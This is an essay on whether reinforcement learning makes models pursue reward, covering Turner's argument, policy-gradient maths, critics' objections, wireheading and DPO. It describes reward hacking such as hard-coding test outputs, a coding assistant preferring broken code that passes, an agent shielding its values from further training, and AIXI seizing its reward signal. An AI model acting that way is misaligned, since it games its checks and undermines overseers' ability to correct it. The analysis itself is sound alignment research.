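People who hold the rival view start by asking which policy a training run will produce. Knowing that the reward misranks some policies doesn't answer that question. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that training a model on reward does not generally produce a model that wants reward. The result depends on which actions the model tried, what its network was computing when it tried them, and how each update generalized to situations outside training. The policy with the highest possible reward may have no influence on these factors.

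Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods follow the update rule Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇ log π(a | s) and don't plan with a simulator of the environment. Developers commonly apply them to language models.

The essay's target is also narrow. Turner calls a model a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Such a coding assistant would choose broken software that is recorded as passing over working software that the tests reject. The definition concerns choices, so a model can meet it without searching internally or representing reward anywhere in its network.

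### How reward changes a policy

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update while the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens computations such as one that reaches for any rubbish in the centre of the camera's view. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, and may be able to reach it. Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to press the button, because its past updates strengthened computations about rubbish and none aimed at the button. He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" suggests something the recipient enjoys and wants.

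He does describe a way for a learner to become a reward optimizer. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with the others, and the person may come to eat for the reward. The most direct route to wanting reward therefore starts with a learner that already sometimes acts for reward.

Turner also claimed in the original essay that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022, because an update can also create computations that did not exist before. Otherwise, no network could learn anything from random starting parameters. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued similarly in the comments that, on Turner's reasoning, it should be surprising that GPT-3 learned to process the meanings of words, since no such computation existed at the start of training. In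 the corrected essay, Turner says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

This version has an exact form. When a small training step rewards action a in situation s, the effect on another action a′ in another situation s′ is approximately

Δ log π(a′ | s′) ≈ α Ψ ∇ log π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a′ | s′)

Here α is the learning rate and Ψ is the reward or advantage. The dot multiplies the two lists of slopes entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is large when the same parameters raise the probability of both actions, and zero when the two actions share no parameters. Reward enters only through Ψ. The other behaviours that become more likely along with the rewarded one depend on the dot product, which depends on the network's design and everything it has already learned. In Turner's example, someone who already runs from wolves has a frightening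 encounter with a bear and easily learns to run from large furry animals in general, because they already have most of the concept.

### Many policies earn the same reward

Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts describe every situation the robot can meet, and it has two possible actions in each. There are then 2²⁰ situations, or 1,048,576. If training covers 1,000 of them and rewards only the right action in each, the reward doesn't specify an action in the other 1,047,576, so 2 to the power 1,047,576 policies earn the full reward. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits many hypotheses equally well. A learning method's inductive bias then has to decide between them.

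Most of these policies behave erratically outside the training situations, and no useful learner would pick one of them. A learner generalizes only because its bias favours regular policies. The dispute is about which regularity it learns. The robot might learn to put rubbish in bins, to get the button pressed, to please the person holding the button, or to follow some mixture of habits with no short description.

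Turner uses this point against the argument that training selects models for high reward and so must produce models that value reward. If the robot gets reward exactly when it bins rubbish, then selecting for reward selects equally strongly for binning rubbish and for anything else that always accompanies the two. If the robot always works in a room with blue walls, few people would predict that it will come to value blue walls, and Turner asks why anyone should single out reward.

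The argument holds only when reward closely matches whatever accompanies it. A robot needs a charged battery to earn reward, but it earns nothing if it only charges its battery, so training does not select for charging as an end in itself. The argument is also weaker when the signal is a faulty proxy, because some policy may then earn more reward by departing from the task. It still matters whether training would find that policy.

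### A button that the policy almost never presses

Let the robot now be able to reach the reward button. At each attempt it either tidies, with probability 0.999999 and a reward of 1, or presses the button, with probability 0.000001 and a reward of 100. For a single choice like this one, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the slope of the expected reward with respect to each action's logit:

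π(a) × (r(a) − average reward)

The average reward is 0.999999 × 1 + 0.000001 × 100 = 1.000099. The slope for pressing the button is therefore 0.000001 × (100 − 1.000099), or about +0.000099, and the slope for tidying is about −0.000099. Both slopes are tiny, but they push the model towards pressing the button.

However, a training run follows the samples it happens to draw, not the expected slope. With a baseline of 1, tidying has an advantage of zero, so the policy doesn't change until the first button press. Without a baseline, every successful tidying makes pressing the button slightly less likely.

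| Attempts | Chance of at least one press, baseline of 1 | Chance without a baseline, step size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 50% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 91% |

With a baseline of 1 and a step size of 0.01, a single press makes the next press about seven times as likely. With a step size of 0.5, as in the earlier toy calculation, the robot presses the button at nearly every attempt from then on.

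People who hold the proxy view can point to the direction of the slope and the bottom row of the table, since a long enough run almost always reaches the button and the large reward then dominates training. Turner's side can point to the top row, where about 99 in 100 runs of 10,000 attempts end with a robot that has never pressed the button. The reward of 100 had no effect on the parameters in those runs, and a reward of a million would have had none either. Predicting the robot's behaviour from the highest-scoring policy would therefore be wrong for nearly all runs of this length.

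How much this protects a real model depends on how rarely the model tries the shortcut. One in a million may be realistic for an act such as overwriting the file that stores the reward, but not for the shortcuts the Qwen Team found, which their model used often. An action the robot has never tried can also become more likely. If the robot earned reward for pressing light switches, the dot product between pressing a switch and pressing the reward button might be large, and training on switches would then make pressing the button more likely.

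Turner adds that a sophisticated agent might keep the probability low on purpose. He imagines an agent that has learned from past rewards to seek raspberries, and a maze that contains a blueberry worth a reward of 100. If the agent can predict that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, it has a reason to stay out of the maze, because the change would lead it to collect fewer raspberries. Turner and Steve Byrnes, another AI researcher, both compare this to people who avoid addictive drugs because they can foresee the addiction. This only works if the agent understands its own training before it encounters the blueberry. Until it does, Turner advises keeping the button out of its reach.

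### Theorems that guarantee the best policy

With unlimited attempts the robot is certain to press the button, and theorems about policy gradients extend this result to any finite number of actions. *Small steps no more* (2025) considers a single choice that the learner repeats forever. It proves that the sampled update converges with probability 1 to the action with the highest average reward, whatever constant learning rate the developers pick. (The proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward.)

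The learner explores without being forced to. The update for a sampled action contains the factor 1 − π(a), which shrinks as the policy becomes more certain, so the policy commits to an action only slowly. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that, for suitable constant step sizes, no action's probability falls faster than in proportion to 1/t after t steps. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the learner tries every action infinitely often. Some faster methods lack this property. *Small steps no more* notes that the natural policy gradient, which takes more aggressive steps, has a positive chance of repeating one inferior action forever.

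Turner anticipated an objection based on convergence theorems. He replied that an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real agents won't explore that way and the theorems don't apply to them. He is right about irreversible actions, which are missing from a model where the same choice repeats forever. But he treats exploration as something a sensible agent would avoid, and the later proofs show that ordinary policy gradients produce a minimal form of it by themselves.

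A better reply is that the starting policy affects how long convergence takes. Mei, Xiao and colleagues followed the exact gradient for three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy was close to the best one after 100 steps when the starting probabilities were 5%, 1% and 94%. When they were 1%, 5% and 94%, it first moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to get away from it.

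Mei and colleagues also prove that the shortfall in reward after t steps is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. The bound requires rewards between 0 and 1, so the button example needs rewards of 1 and 0.01 instead of 100 and 1. Since c is one in a million, the bound is uninformative for the first trillion steps. But with the exact gradient and the paper's step size of 0.4, the robot turns toward the button after only about 1.3 million steps. This time is inversely proportional to the initial probability of pressing the button, so an action a thousand times less likely would take a thousand times as long.

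For tasks with many steps, the result also assumes that training starts in every possible situation with some positive probability. Mei and colleagues give an example in which the result fails without this assumption. If training never visits a situation, the gradient there is zero and the policy keeps whatever behaviour it had. No training run on a language model starts in every possible situation. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) describes a different obstacle. In the task it constructs, the right action in some situations becomes steadily less likely while the policy is still learning what to do in others, which makes later recovery extremely slow.

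These theorems also leave out generalization, the part of learning that matters most to the rival view. They describe a policy as a table with a separate number for every action in every situation. The dot product between two different situations in such a table is always zero, so a step in one situation never directly changes behaviour in another. The theorems therefore cover learners that do not generalize at all, and they do not show how a network will act in situations it never visited.

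### Agents that plan

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects that the claim fails even for model-free methods, because a model-free method can train a network that plans. His example is a machine with two levers, where the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. A simple network without memory, trained by a policy gradient, learns to pull the left lever. If someone then freezes its parameters and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling the left one, because it has learned a habit.

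A network with memory can behave differently if it sees its past rewards and trains on machines whose levers sometimes swap. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches to the right one, even though its parameters are now fixed. Training has built a second learning process inside the network, one that responds to whatever numbers arrive through the reward input. Gwern regards such results as standard in research on networks that learn to learn, and adds that the outcome depends on the environment, the data and the amount of computation.

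This shows that a model-free method can produce more than habits, but not that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task, so the network has nothing else to neglect for the sake of reward. A test that could tell the difference would need one lever that completes a task and another that only changes the number at the reward input.

Gwern and Turner also disagree about programs that plan by design. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches through possible continuations of a game and uses a trained network to estimate the value of the positions it reaches. Gwern argues that the program optimizes its reward, which is winning. With enough search, it reaches the ends of games, where the rules determine the result, and errors in the network's estimates stop mattering. Such programs give up pieces or territory when doing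 so makes a win more likely. Turner answers that most of AlphaZero's optimization relies on the network's estimates rather than on searching over the reward directly, and those estimates may track something that merely accompanied winning in the past.

The more a system chooses its actions by searching over outcomes that the reward itself scores, the less its learned estimates can pull it toward anything else. This hardly matters in chess, where winning is also the intended goal. It would matter for an agent that planned its actions in a company's computer system and scored each plan by the reward it expected to receive. Such an agent would be close to a reward optimizer by construction, and Turner's argument gives no reason to expect otherwise. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward, would seize control of its reward signal. He considers this irrelevant in practice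 because, as far as he knows, no real training method approaches AIXI.

The raspberry example has the same problem. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Jacob Cannell points out that an agent able to predict how the blueberry would change it could also predict the reward of 100, and he bets that a planning agent would go and get it. That follows if the agent scores its plans by predicted reward, but an agent that scores them by what it has already learned to seek could foresee the reward and still stay out of the maze.

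### Selection and the comparison with evolution

Christiano agrees that gradient descent won't find the best possible policy, but he thinks Turner dismisses selection too quickly. If a model understands the world well, a policy of choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task. If one model scores higher than another, that is a strong reason to expect training to find it. Lukas Finnveden adds that the two policies may differ in far more ordinary cases than the button. A model trained on people's ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will reward.

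Suppose an idealized learner follows the rules of probability exactly and starts with odds of a million to one in favour of "complete the task" over "earn the reward". If each training example favours the second hypothesis by 1%, the odds are even after about 1,400 examples. If the examples favour neither, the odds never change. Gradient descent doesn't follow these rules, so the numbers don't carry over to real networks. But inductive bias plainly matters more when two hypotheses score equally than when one steadily scores higher. Turner's point about everything that goes along with reward is therefore most convincing for a sound signal, and less convincing for one with a wide proxy gap that the model regularly encounters.

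Turner generally replies to selection arguments by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on copies of their genes, directly and through relatives. But it did not produce organisms that aim at it. People want food, sex and friendship, and most never think about copies of their genes. Selecting for something does not always produce an agent that optimizes for it, so on Turner's view, the fact that training selects for reward does not by itself show that a trained model will want reward.

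The comparison refutes a universal rule, since that takes only one counterexample, but it is weaker evidence about what usually happens. Christiano replies that people do have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, and that further selection would make it stronger. The comparison is also limited because our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, a point neither of them dwells on. Natural selection could not have favoured those who consciously aimed at fitness. It could only shape desires for things our ancestors recognized, such as food or a mate.

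Turner also appeals to what people learn within a lifetime. Many people value their friends or their dogs more than the activity of their brain's reward circuits, and would refuse to have those circuits stimulated directly. Christiano finds this uninformative because the brain does much besides learning from reward. The example also only partly supports Turner's case, since he accepts that some people value reward strongly and many value it a little. He expects trained agents to acquire a similar secondary interest in reward.

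### What Turner withdrew in 2025

One of Turner's 2022 arguments depended on the order in which a model learns. For reward to become a model's main goal, he reasoned, the model would have to pursue reward early in training, before other goals took hold. But at that stage it would have no concept of reward, and by the time it acquired one, it would already have another goal, such as cleaning rooms.

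Turner withdrew this argument in 2025. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text what reward is and how an AI system might pursue it, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from its first step. Turner had written in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how such earlier training would affect the argument. He later explained that he had been thinking mainly of robots that learn by acting in the world.

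The concession weakens the argument from the button example, because the starting probability may be much higher than one in a million. At one in a thousand, 10,000 attempts would include at least one press 99.995% of the time. It also weakens the comparison with evolution, since a language model starts reinforcement learning with the kind of concept that our ancestors lacked. But having a concept is different from acting on it, and a model that has the concept of reward also has the concept of working software.

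Another reason Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022 is that language models are trained on many descriptions of clever AI systems that chase reward, and a model that identifies itself as such a system might imitate them. He also suspects that developers could produce a reward optimizer deliberately, perhaps just by telling a model to prioritize reward. He still maintains that reinforcement learning does not produce reward optimizers by definition and that realistic reward functions do not represent goals. He has also published forecasts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

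In the same reassessment he argues that nearly all observed reward hacking is specification gaming, such as hard-coding the outputs of tests, and that his essay was never about that. This distinction answers much of the apparent counterevidence, but it also limits how much his claim can settle in the dispute over proxies. He argues only against the idea that a model comes to value the reward itself, so a model could still learn to aim at passing tests. His own account of reward explains how a faulty test could teach it to, because the update strengthens whatever computations led to the pass.

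### Which goal the bias favours

Even if inductive bias determines which high-reward policy a model learns, that policy might be a bad one. A reply to Turner, *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, accepts his main claim but argues that wireheading remains a serious possibility. Wireheading means taking direct control of one's own reward signal, as a person might with electrodes in the brain.

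The reply starts from the fact that an agent and its reward mechanism are both parts of the physical world, so a policy has to aim at something physical rather than at reward in the abstract. It could aim at rubbish in bins, a large number in a particular memory register, or the state of a single transistor, and any of these aims could earn high reward. Which one emerges depends on the power of the learning algorithm, how easily a policy can carry out the shortcut, and the inductive bias. In the comments below the post, one participant suggests that if the simplest policy cares about memory registers, training will probably produce that policy. Another doubts that arguments from simplicity predict much about neural networks. If that doubt is justified, it applies equally to the hope that tidying is the simplest thing for the robot to learn.

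The reply also interprets the human case differently from Turner. It treats the brain's reward circuits as the learning algorithm and the rest of the brain as the policy. In this account, most people avoid wireheading because the policy is smarter than the reward circuits and keeps dangerous rewards out of reach. Addiction happens when the policy fails to predict how a reward will affect it, and the simpler circuits reshape its desires.

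A bias can also lead to a wrong goal unrelated to reward, as when an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin that earned its reward. In a comment on Turner's essay, Hubinger wrote that he thought its basic point was already in the 2019 paper on learned optimization. That paper treats this point as a reason for concern, because developers who cannot make a model pursue the objective they specify cannot count on it to pursue the goal they intend either.

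Turner proposes that developers should stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximize and instead ask which rewards build good habits of thought in a model. He admits in the comments that he has relatively little idea how to do this, because he doesn't know how a schedule of rewards affects what a network learns to compute. Richard Ngo, another researcher, replies that even without fully understanding that relationship, we can expect that rewarding a model for lying will tend to make it less honest. If Ngo is right, the signal still has a large influence on what a model values, and the claim that inductive bias decides is too strong. With the same network and starting parameters, a different reward would usually produce a different model.

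The argument that a sophisticated agent would leave the reward button alone is only partly reassuring, because the agent would do so to protect its present aims, whatever they are, from further training. Byrnes welcomes the chance that agents might avoid wireheading this way, but he worries that they might also lock in their values before those values match what the developers want.

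## Whether methods without a reward function still optimize a signal

Both sides have argued mostly about reinforcement learning, where developers choose a reward. Several other methods have no reward function. A model can learn by copying text or reading descriptions of good conduct, and developers can alter its parameters directly. If one of these methods optimizes nothing, then some training procedures don't need a computable signal, and developers may be able to avoid the proxy problem.

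### What would count as optimizing

Any training procedure can be described as optimizing some quantity. Suppose a procedure takes a model through the parameter settings θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_T and never returns to an earlier one. Let a quantity equal T − t at θ_t and T + 1 at every other setting. Each step lowers this quantity, and training ends at its minimum. This works even if the procedure changes the parameters at random. But nobody can write the quantity down until training is over, so it can't be used to predict what training will do.

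The same objection arises in the theory of rational agents. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses a version from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who observes that any behaviour maximizes expected utility under some utility function. This is true even of a creature that just twitches, so the existence of such a function doesn't show that the creature has a goal.

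A perfect reward function is just as easy to define in theory. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) consider the set of all histories in which an agent behaves acceptably. If an agent were rewarded only when its history belonged to this set, every optimal policy would behave acceptably. They add that in practice a reward model must be able to represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalize correctly. Showing that a function exists therefore doesn't support either side of the argument.

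"The procedure optimizes a signal" can mean any of three things:

- The procedure computes its changes to the model from data.
- The changes lower a quantity that someone could have stated before training. (A reward counts if its sign is reversed.)
- Training ends close to the lowest value that this quantity can take.

The minimization that Maier and colleagues start from describes the problem developers set, but the updates they use may not make progress on it. In long tasks, developers often discount rewards by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. The exact gradient of the discounted total also multiplies the contribution of step t by γᵗ, but many programs omit this factor. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function, and that in some tasks it leads toward the worst possible policy.

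A simpler rule moves two parameters around a circle in very small steps. No quantity can fall at every step, because after a full turn it would have to be lower than it was at the same point before. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) accepts Nota and Thomas's result but treats the update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted total. That seems a fair account of what developers are trying to do. When γ is 1, a common choice for language models, the missing factor makes no difference.

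So whether a method lowers a stated quantity is a real question. For each method below, it also matters which policy would minimize that quantity and where the developers' intended goal enters the method.

### Imitating human text

A language model's first stage of training lowers the next-token loss. Write p(y) for the frequency with which people continue a given text with y, and q(y) for the model's probability. The average loss is

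−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) measures how unpredictable people's continuations are, and training can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's frequencies, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The optimum is therefore a model that, for every text, produces each continuation as often as people do.

Imitation has a proxy gap because its loss differs from what developers want. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. A coding assistant should likewise recognize common programming mistakes without making them. The imitation loss, however, ranks a model that repeats the misconception half the time above one that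 never does.

However, its optimum is of a different kind from that of a reward. In this example, the loss is 0.69 when the model asserts the misconception half the time and 1.20 when it does so 90% of the time. Suppose that developers instead reward each answer with its average rating from people, and that the misconception averages 0.51 and the truth 0.49. The expected reward then rises linearly with the probability of asserting the misconception, so the best policy asserts it every time. An error of one or two points in the ratings is therefore enough to change every answer, while an error of one point in the text frequencies would move the optimum of imitation by one point.

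In general, a policy that maximizes a reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however strange that answer is. Imitation instead has its optimum at a pattern already present in the data, and heavier training brings the model closer to that pattern. Imitation also takes its actions from human text, setting Ψ to 1 in the update Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇ log π(a | s), so it never directly reinforces a shortcut that only the model would produce. A learned reward does not provide this protection. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which an agent learned an Atari game from a frozen reward model. During training, the score assigned by the reward model rose while the real game score collapsed.

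Large models are close to optimal at predicting single tokens but further from it over long texts. An excess loss of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, which makes a typical human text about 22,000 times less likely under the model than under people's true frequencies. A model writing a long text also builds on its own earlier words, which can lead it into situations absent from its training text, where its behaviour depends on how it generalizes.

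The main drawback of imitation is that someone has to demonstrate the behaviour. Leike and colleagues note that learning from demonstrations typically doesn't produce performance far above human level. They prefer learned rewards because people can often judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it.

Developers can train a model to outperform its demonstrations by filtering what it imitates, but the filter then acts as a reward. Suppose the coding assistant writes many patches, and its developers keep the ones that pass the tests, train it to imitate those, and repeat. At first, 10% of its patches are hard-coded and always pass, while the other 90% are real repairs that pass half the time. If the assistant matches the filtered frequencies exactly, hard-coded patches make up 18% of its output after one round, 78% after five and 99% after ten. Although the assistant only imitates in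 each round, repeating the process pushes the pass rate toward its maximum. The loss function is the same in every round, so whether imitation protects against optimizing a proxy depends on where the imitated text comes from.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, learns from people's comparisons of answers without training a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues start from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is the expected reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from a starting model, π_ref. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy under this objective is

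π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Any policy can take the place of π* here, so every policy is the best one for some reward. This is close to the triviality objection again, and the implicit reward, β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], would mean little if nothing else constrained it. The constraint comes from the comparisons. A standard statistical model, due to Bradley and Terry, sets the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The term with Z(x) cancels in the difference, which leaves the DPO loss for one comparison:

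−log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Developers can state this loss before training, and gradient descent lowers it. With β at 0.1, the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one must rise by a factor of about 3.5 billion before the implicit reward predicts a 90% preference. Over a 200-token answer, that is only about 12% per token. The optimum depends on the labels. If many people judge each pair, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward predicts the share of people who preferred each answer. If each pair has a single label and the labels don't conflict, the loss can keep falling as the ratios grow, so training has no finite optimum.

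The intended goal enters DPO only through people's choices, so DPO has a proxy even though it has no reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether DPO also deteriorates under optimization pressure. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

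As the models moved further from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell. Models with a weak penalty for moving performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The largest model and models trained with the IPO loss declined less, and a correction for the length of the summaries did not prevent the decline. Within each model size, the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting people's choices had no discernible relationship to the win rate. The models were small by current standards, and GPT-4's judgement is itself a proxy.

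Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the fact that the comparisons don't determine a single policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, a policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimizes the loss, and so does one with probabilities of 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, models trained with each of the three losses put substantial probability on sequences that were not in the data. This is closer to the rival view's point that many policies satisfy the same signal than to exploiting a faulty score, since nobody gave C a high score.

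DPO can also fail when the network can't express people's true reward. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show that DPO then finds the closest match among the rewards the network can express, and that which match is closest depends on which pairs people compared. In their example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has only one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely.

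Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers. People mostly prefer the first, so DPO raises θ, which makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely. At θ = 0.1, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97, even with unlimited labels that come from the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the average reward can't fall below its starting value. They propose a variant, AuxDPO, with extra variables that compensate for what the network can't express. The example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is, because a network with billions of parameters is far more flexible than this one.

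*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that DPO optimizes a different objective from reinforcement learning from human feedback when the starting model is bad enough. Suppose 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the starting model writes B 100 times as often. With β at 0.1, the penalized objective is highest when the model still writes B about 13 times as often as A. DPO can therefore lower its loss while the model still favours the less popular answer.

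The example is sound, but the conclusion about different objectives goes too far. If comparisons are plentiful and follow the Bradley–Terry model, a sufficiently flexible policy also has its lowest DPO loss at 13 to 1, so the two methods agree. Yang and colleagues also warn that DPO's updates weaken as the model improves, which could leave it stuck. In this example, the weight on a comparison that favours A falls only from 0.5 to 0.39 by the time the answers are equally likely. The warning would matter if the starting model had made B e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as A, as it could with long answers, because the weight would then fall to about 0.00005 by the same point.

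*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes another fault, in which even the preferred answers become less likely, to the limits of a fixed dataset. Some variants of DPO drop the starting model from the loss, and others need only a thumbs up or down for each answer, but they all still minimize a loss computed from people's reactions.

### Written principles and documents

Developers can use a model instead of people to compare answers. They write a principle, such as "prefer the answer that admits when tests failed", and a judge model uses it to pick one of two answers. These choices then train a reward model or enter the DPO loss, so the optimum has the same form as in those methods but depends on the judge's choices instead of people's. Wang and colleagues argue that this moves the proxy gap to the judge, because the policy can learn to give answers that suit the judge rather than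 the principle.

A written principle brings the intended goal into training more directly than a set of labels, since one sentence can cover cases that no labeler compared. But the principle affects the policy only through the judge's choices. If the principle favors admitting failure and the judge counts any apology as an admission, training reinforces apologies.

In another version, the model rewrites its own answers to fit the principles and then learns to imitate the rewrites. The optimum is to match the pattern of the rewrites, and no answer is favored for scoring slightly higher than the rest. The same principles can therefore lead to either kind of optimum, depending on whether the model uses them to rank answers or to rewrite them.

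Fine-tuning on documents is further removed from scoring an assistant's conduct. Developers write, or have a model write, articles and manuals that describe how an assistant behaves, such as one that always reports failed tests. The model trains on them with the ordinary next-token loss, which is lowest for a model that writes such documents well. The developers want an assistant that behaves as described, but the loss never scores the assistant's own patches or reports.

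Whether training on documents about honest reports makes the assistant report honestly depends on how far the two tasks share parameters, which the dot product of gradients in the previous section measures. Two models could have the same loss on the documents while one reports failures and the other hides them. We can therefore infer almost nothing about conduct here from the signal's optimum, as the rival view would predict. Training doesn't score conduct, so the assistant can't use a shortcut to raise that score, but training also can't correct the assistant if it generalizes badly. Turner's concern about stories of reward-chasing AI systems relies on the same generalization from documents to conduct.

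### An assistant that is unsure of its objective

An assistance game formally models a person and an assistant who share one objective that only the person knows. The assistant starts with probabilities over possible objectives, revises them as it watches the person, and chooses the action with the highest expected value under its current probabilities. This addresses the worry that a system will pursue a fixed but mistaken objective.

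Suppose an action is worth 10 points if the person wants it and −20 if not, and asking first subtracts 0.5. An assistant that is 60% sure the person wants it expects −2 from acting at once and 5.5 from asking, so it asks. At 99% it expects 9.7 from acting and 9.4 from asking, so it acts. The assistant therefore stops asking once it is confident enough, and its confidence depends on its assumptions about how people's choices relate to what they want.

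Those assumptions can be wrong. Suppose the assistant considers two objectives equally likely, quick code and readable code, and assumes that people choose what they want 90% of the time. The person wants readable code but, working to a deadline, accepts the quick version in 12 of 20 cases. Each choice multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of the chosen version, so the assistant reaches odds of 6,561 to 1 for quick code and stops asking. The proxy is the assumed link between behaviour and wishes. A richer set of hypotheses, including one about deadlines, would help, but someone would have to think of including it.

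An assistance game also defines an ideal agent without giving a procedure for training a network to behave like one. Developers could train a network on simulated games by reinforcement learning, with the simulated person's objective as the reward. It would then be unclear whether the network's caution carried over to real people. Leike and colleagues point out that even agents that reason optimally from their starting beliefs can fail to converge on the best policy because they explore too little.

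### Random search and direct edits

Evolution strategies avoid computing gradients through the network. The procedure makes many copies of the model, adds random noise εᵢ to the parameters of each, scores the behaviour of every copy, and moves toward the ones that scored well:

θ ← θ + (α / nσ) Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

Here n is the number of copies, σ the size of the noise and Fᵢ the score of copy i. The method does not compute gradients directly, but it still uses a reward, since Fᵢ is the reward for a whole run. On average, the update follows the slope of a smoothed score, which is the model's expected score when random noise is added to its parameters.

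Smoothing changes which solution is best. Suppose a model has one parameter, a shortcut earns 10 within an interval of width 0.01, and an honest solution earns 3 within an interval of width 5. With σ at 1, the smoothed score is about 0.04 at the centre of the shortcut and 2.96 at the centre of the honest solution. Evolution strategies would favour the honest solution, but only because the shortcut's interval is so narrow. If the widths were swapped, the method would favour the shortcut even more strongly than its higher score alone would suggest.

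Some edits need no repeated training. To steer a model's activations (the numbers its layers pass along as it runs), developers can average them over examples of honest reports and subtract the average over dishonest ones. They then add a multiple of the difference whenever the model runs. They compute this vector from labelled examples, without searching for a policy that scores well. Averaging does minimize a quantity, the total squared distance to the data, but that quantity measures how well a point summarizes the examples and does not rank the policies that result from adding the vector. Developers express the intended goal through their choice of examples, and the vector can also pick up anything else that distinguishes the honest examples from the dishonest ones, such as length or tone.

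Weight editing can satisfy the strictest meaning of "optimize" exactly. Let W be the weights of one layer and k the input it receives when the model is about to describe a failed test. Suppose developers want the layer to produce the output v, which leads to an honest report. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this, measured by the sum of squared changes, is

ΔW = (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

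A computer reaches this optimum in one step. The optimum guarantees the output for the input k, but it is not chosen to give the right behaviour for other inputs, whose outputs may also change. Developers often find v by gradient descent on the probability of the words they want, which uses an ordinary loss. They could also set a weight to zero by hand after studying the network. That edit needs no computed signal, though developers would probably test the result before relying on it.

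### How far the claim holds

| Method | Computes changes from data | Lowers a quantity stated in advance | Ends near the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Yes | Yes, the next-token loss | Closely for single tokens, less so for long texts |
| DPO | Yes | Yes, the DPO loss | Often no finite optimum exists |
| Choices by an AI judge | Yes | Yes, the loss of the method that uses them | Depends on that method |
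| Documents about conduct | Yes | Yes, the next-token loss | Possibly, but this leaves conduct open |
| Assistance game | Yes | Yes, expected loss of value under the assistant's beliefs | By definition for the ideal agent, not for a trained network |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | On average, with a smoothed score | No general guarantee |
| Policy gradient without the γᵗ factor | Yes | Not always | Sometimes it approaches the worst policy |
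| Steering vector | Yes | Only a measure of fit to the examples | Exactly, for that measure |
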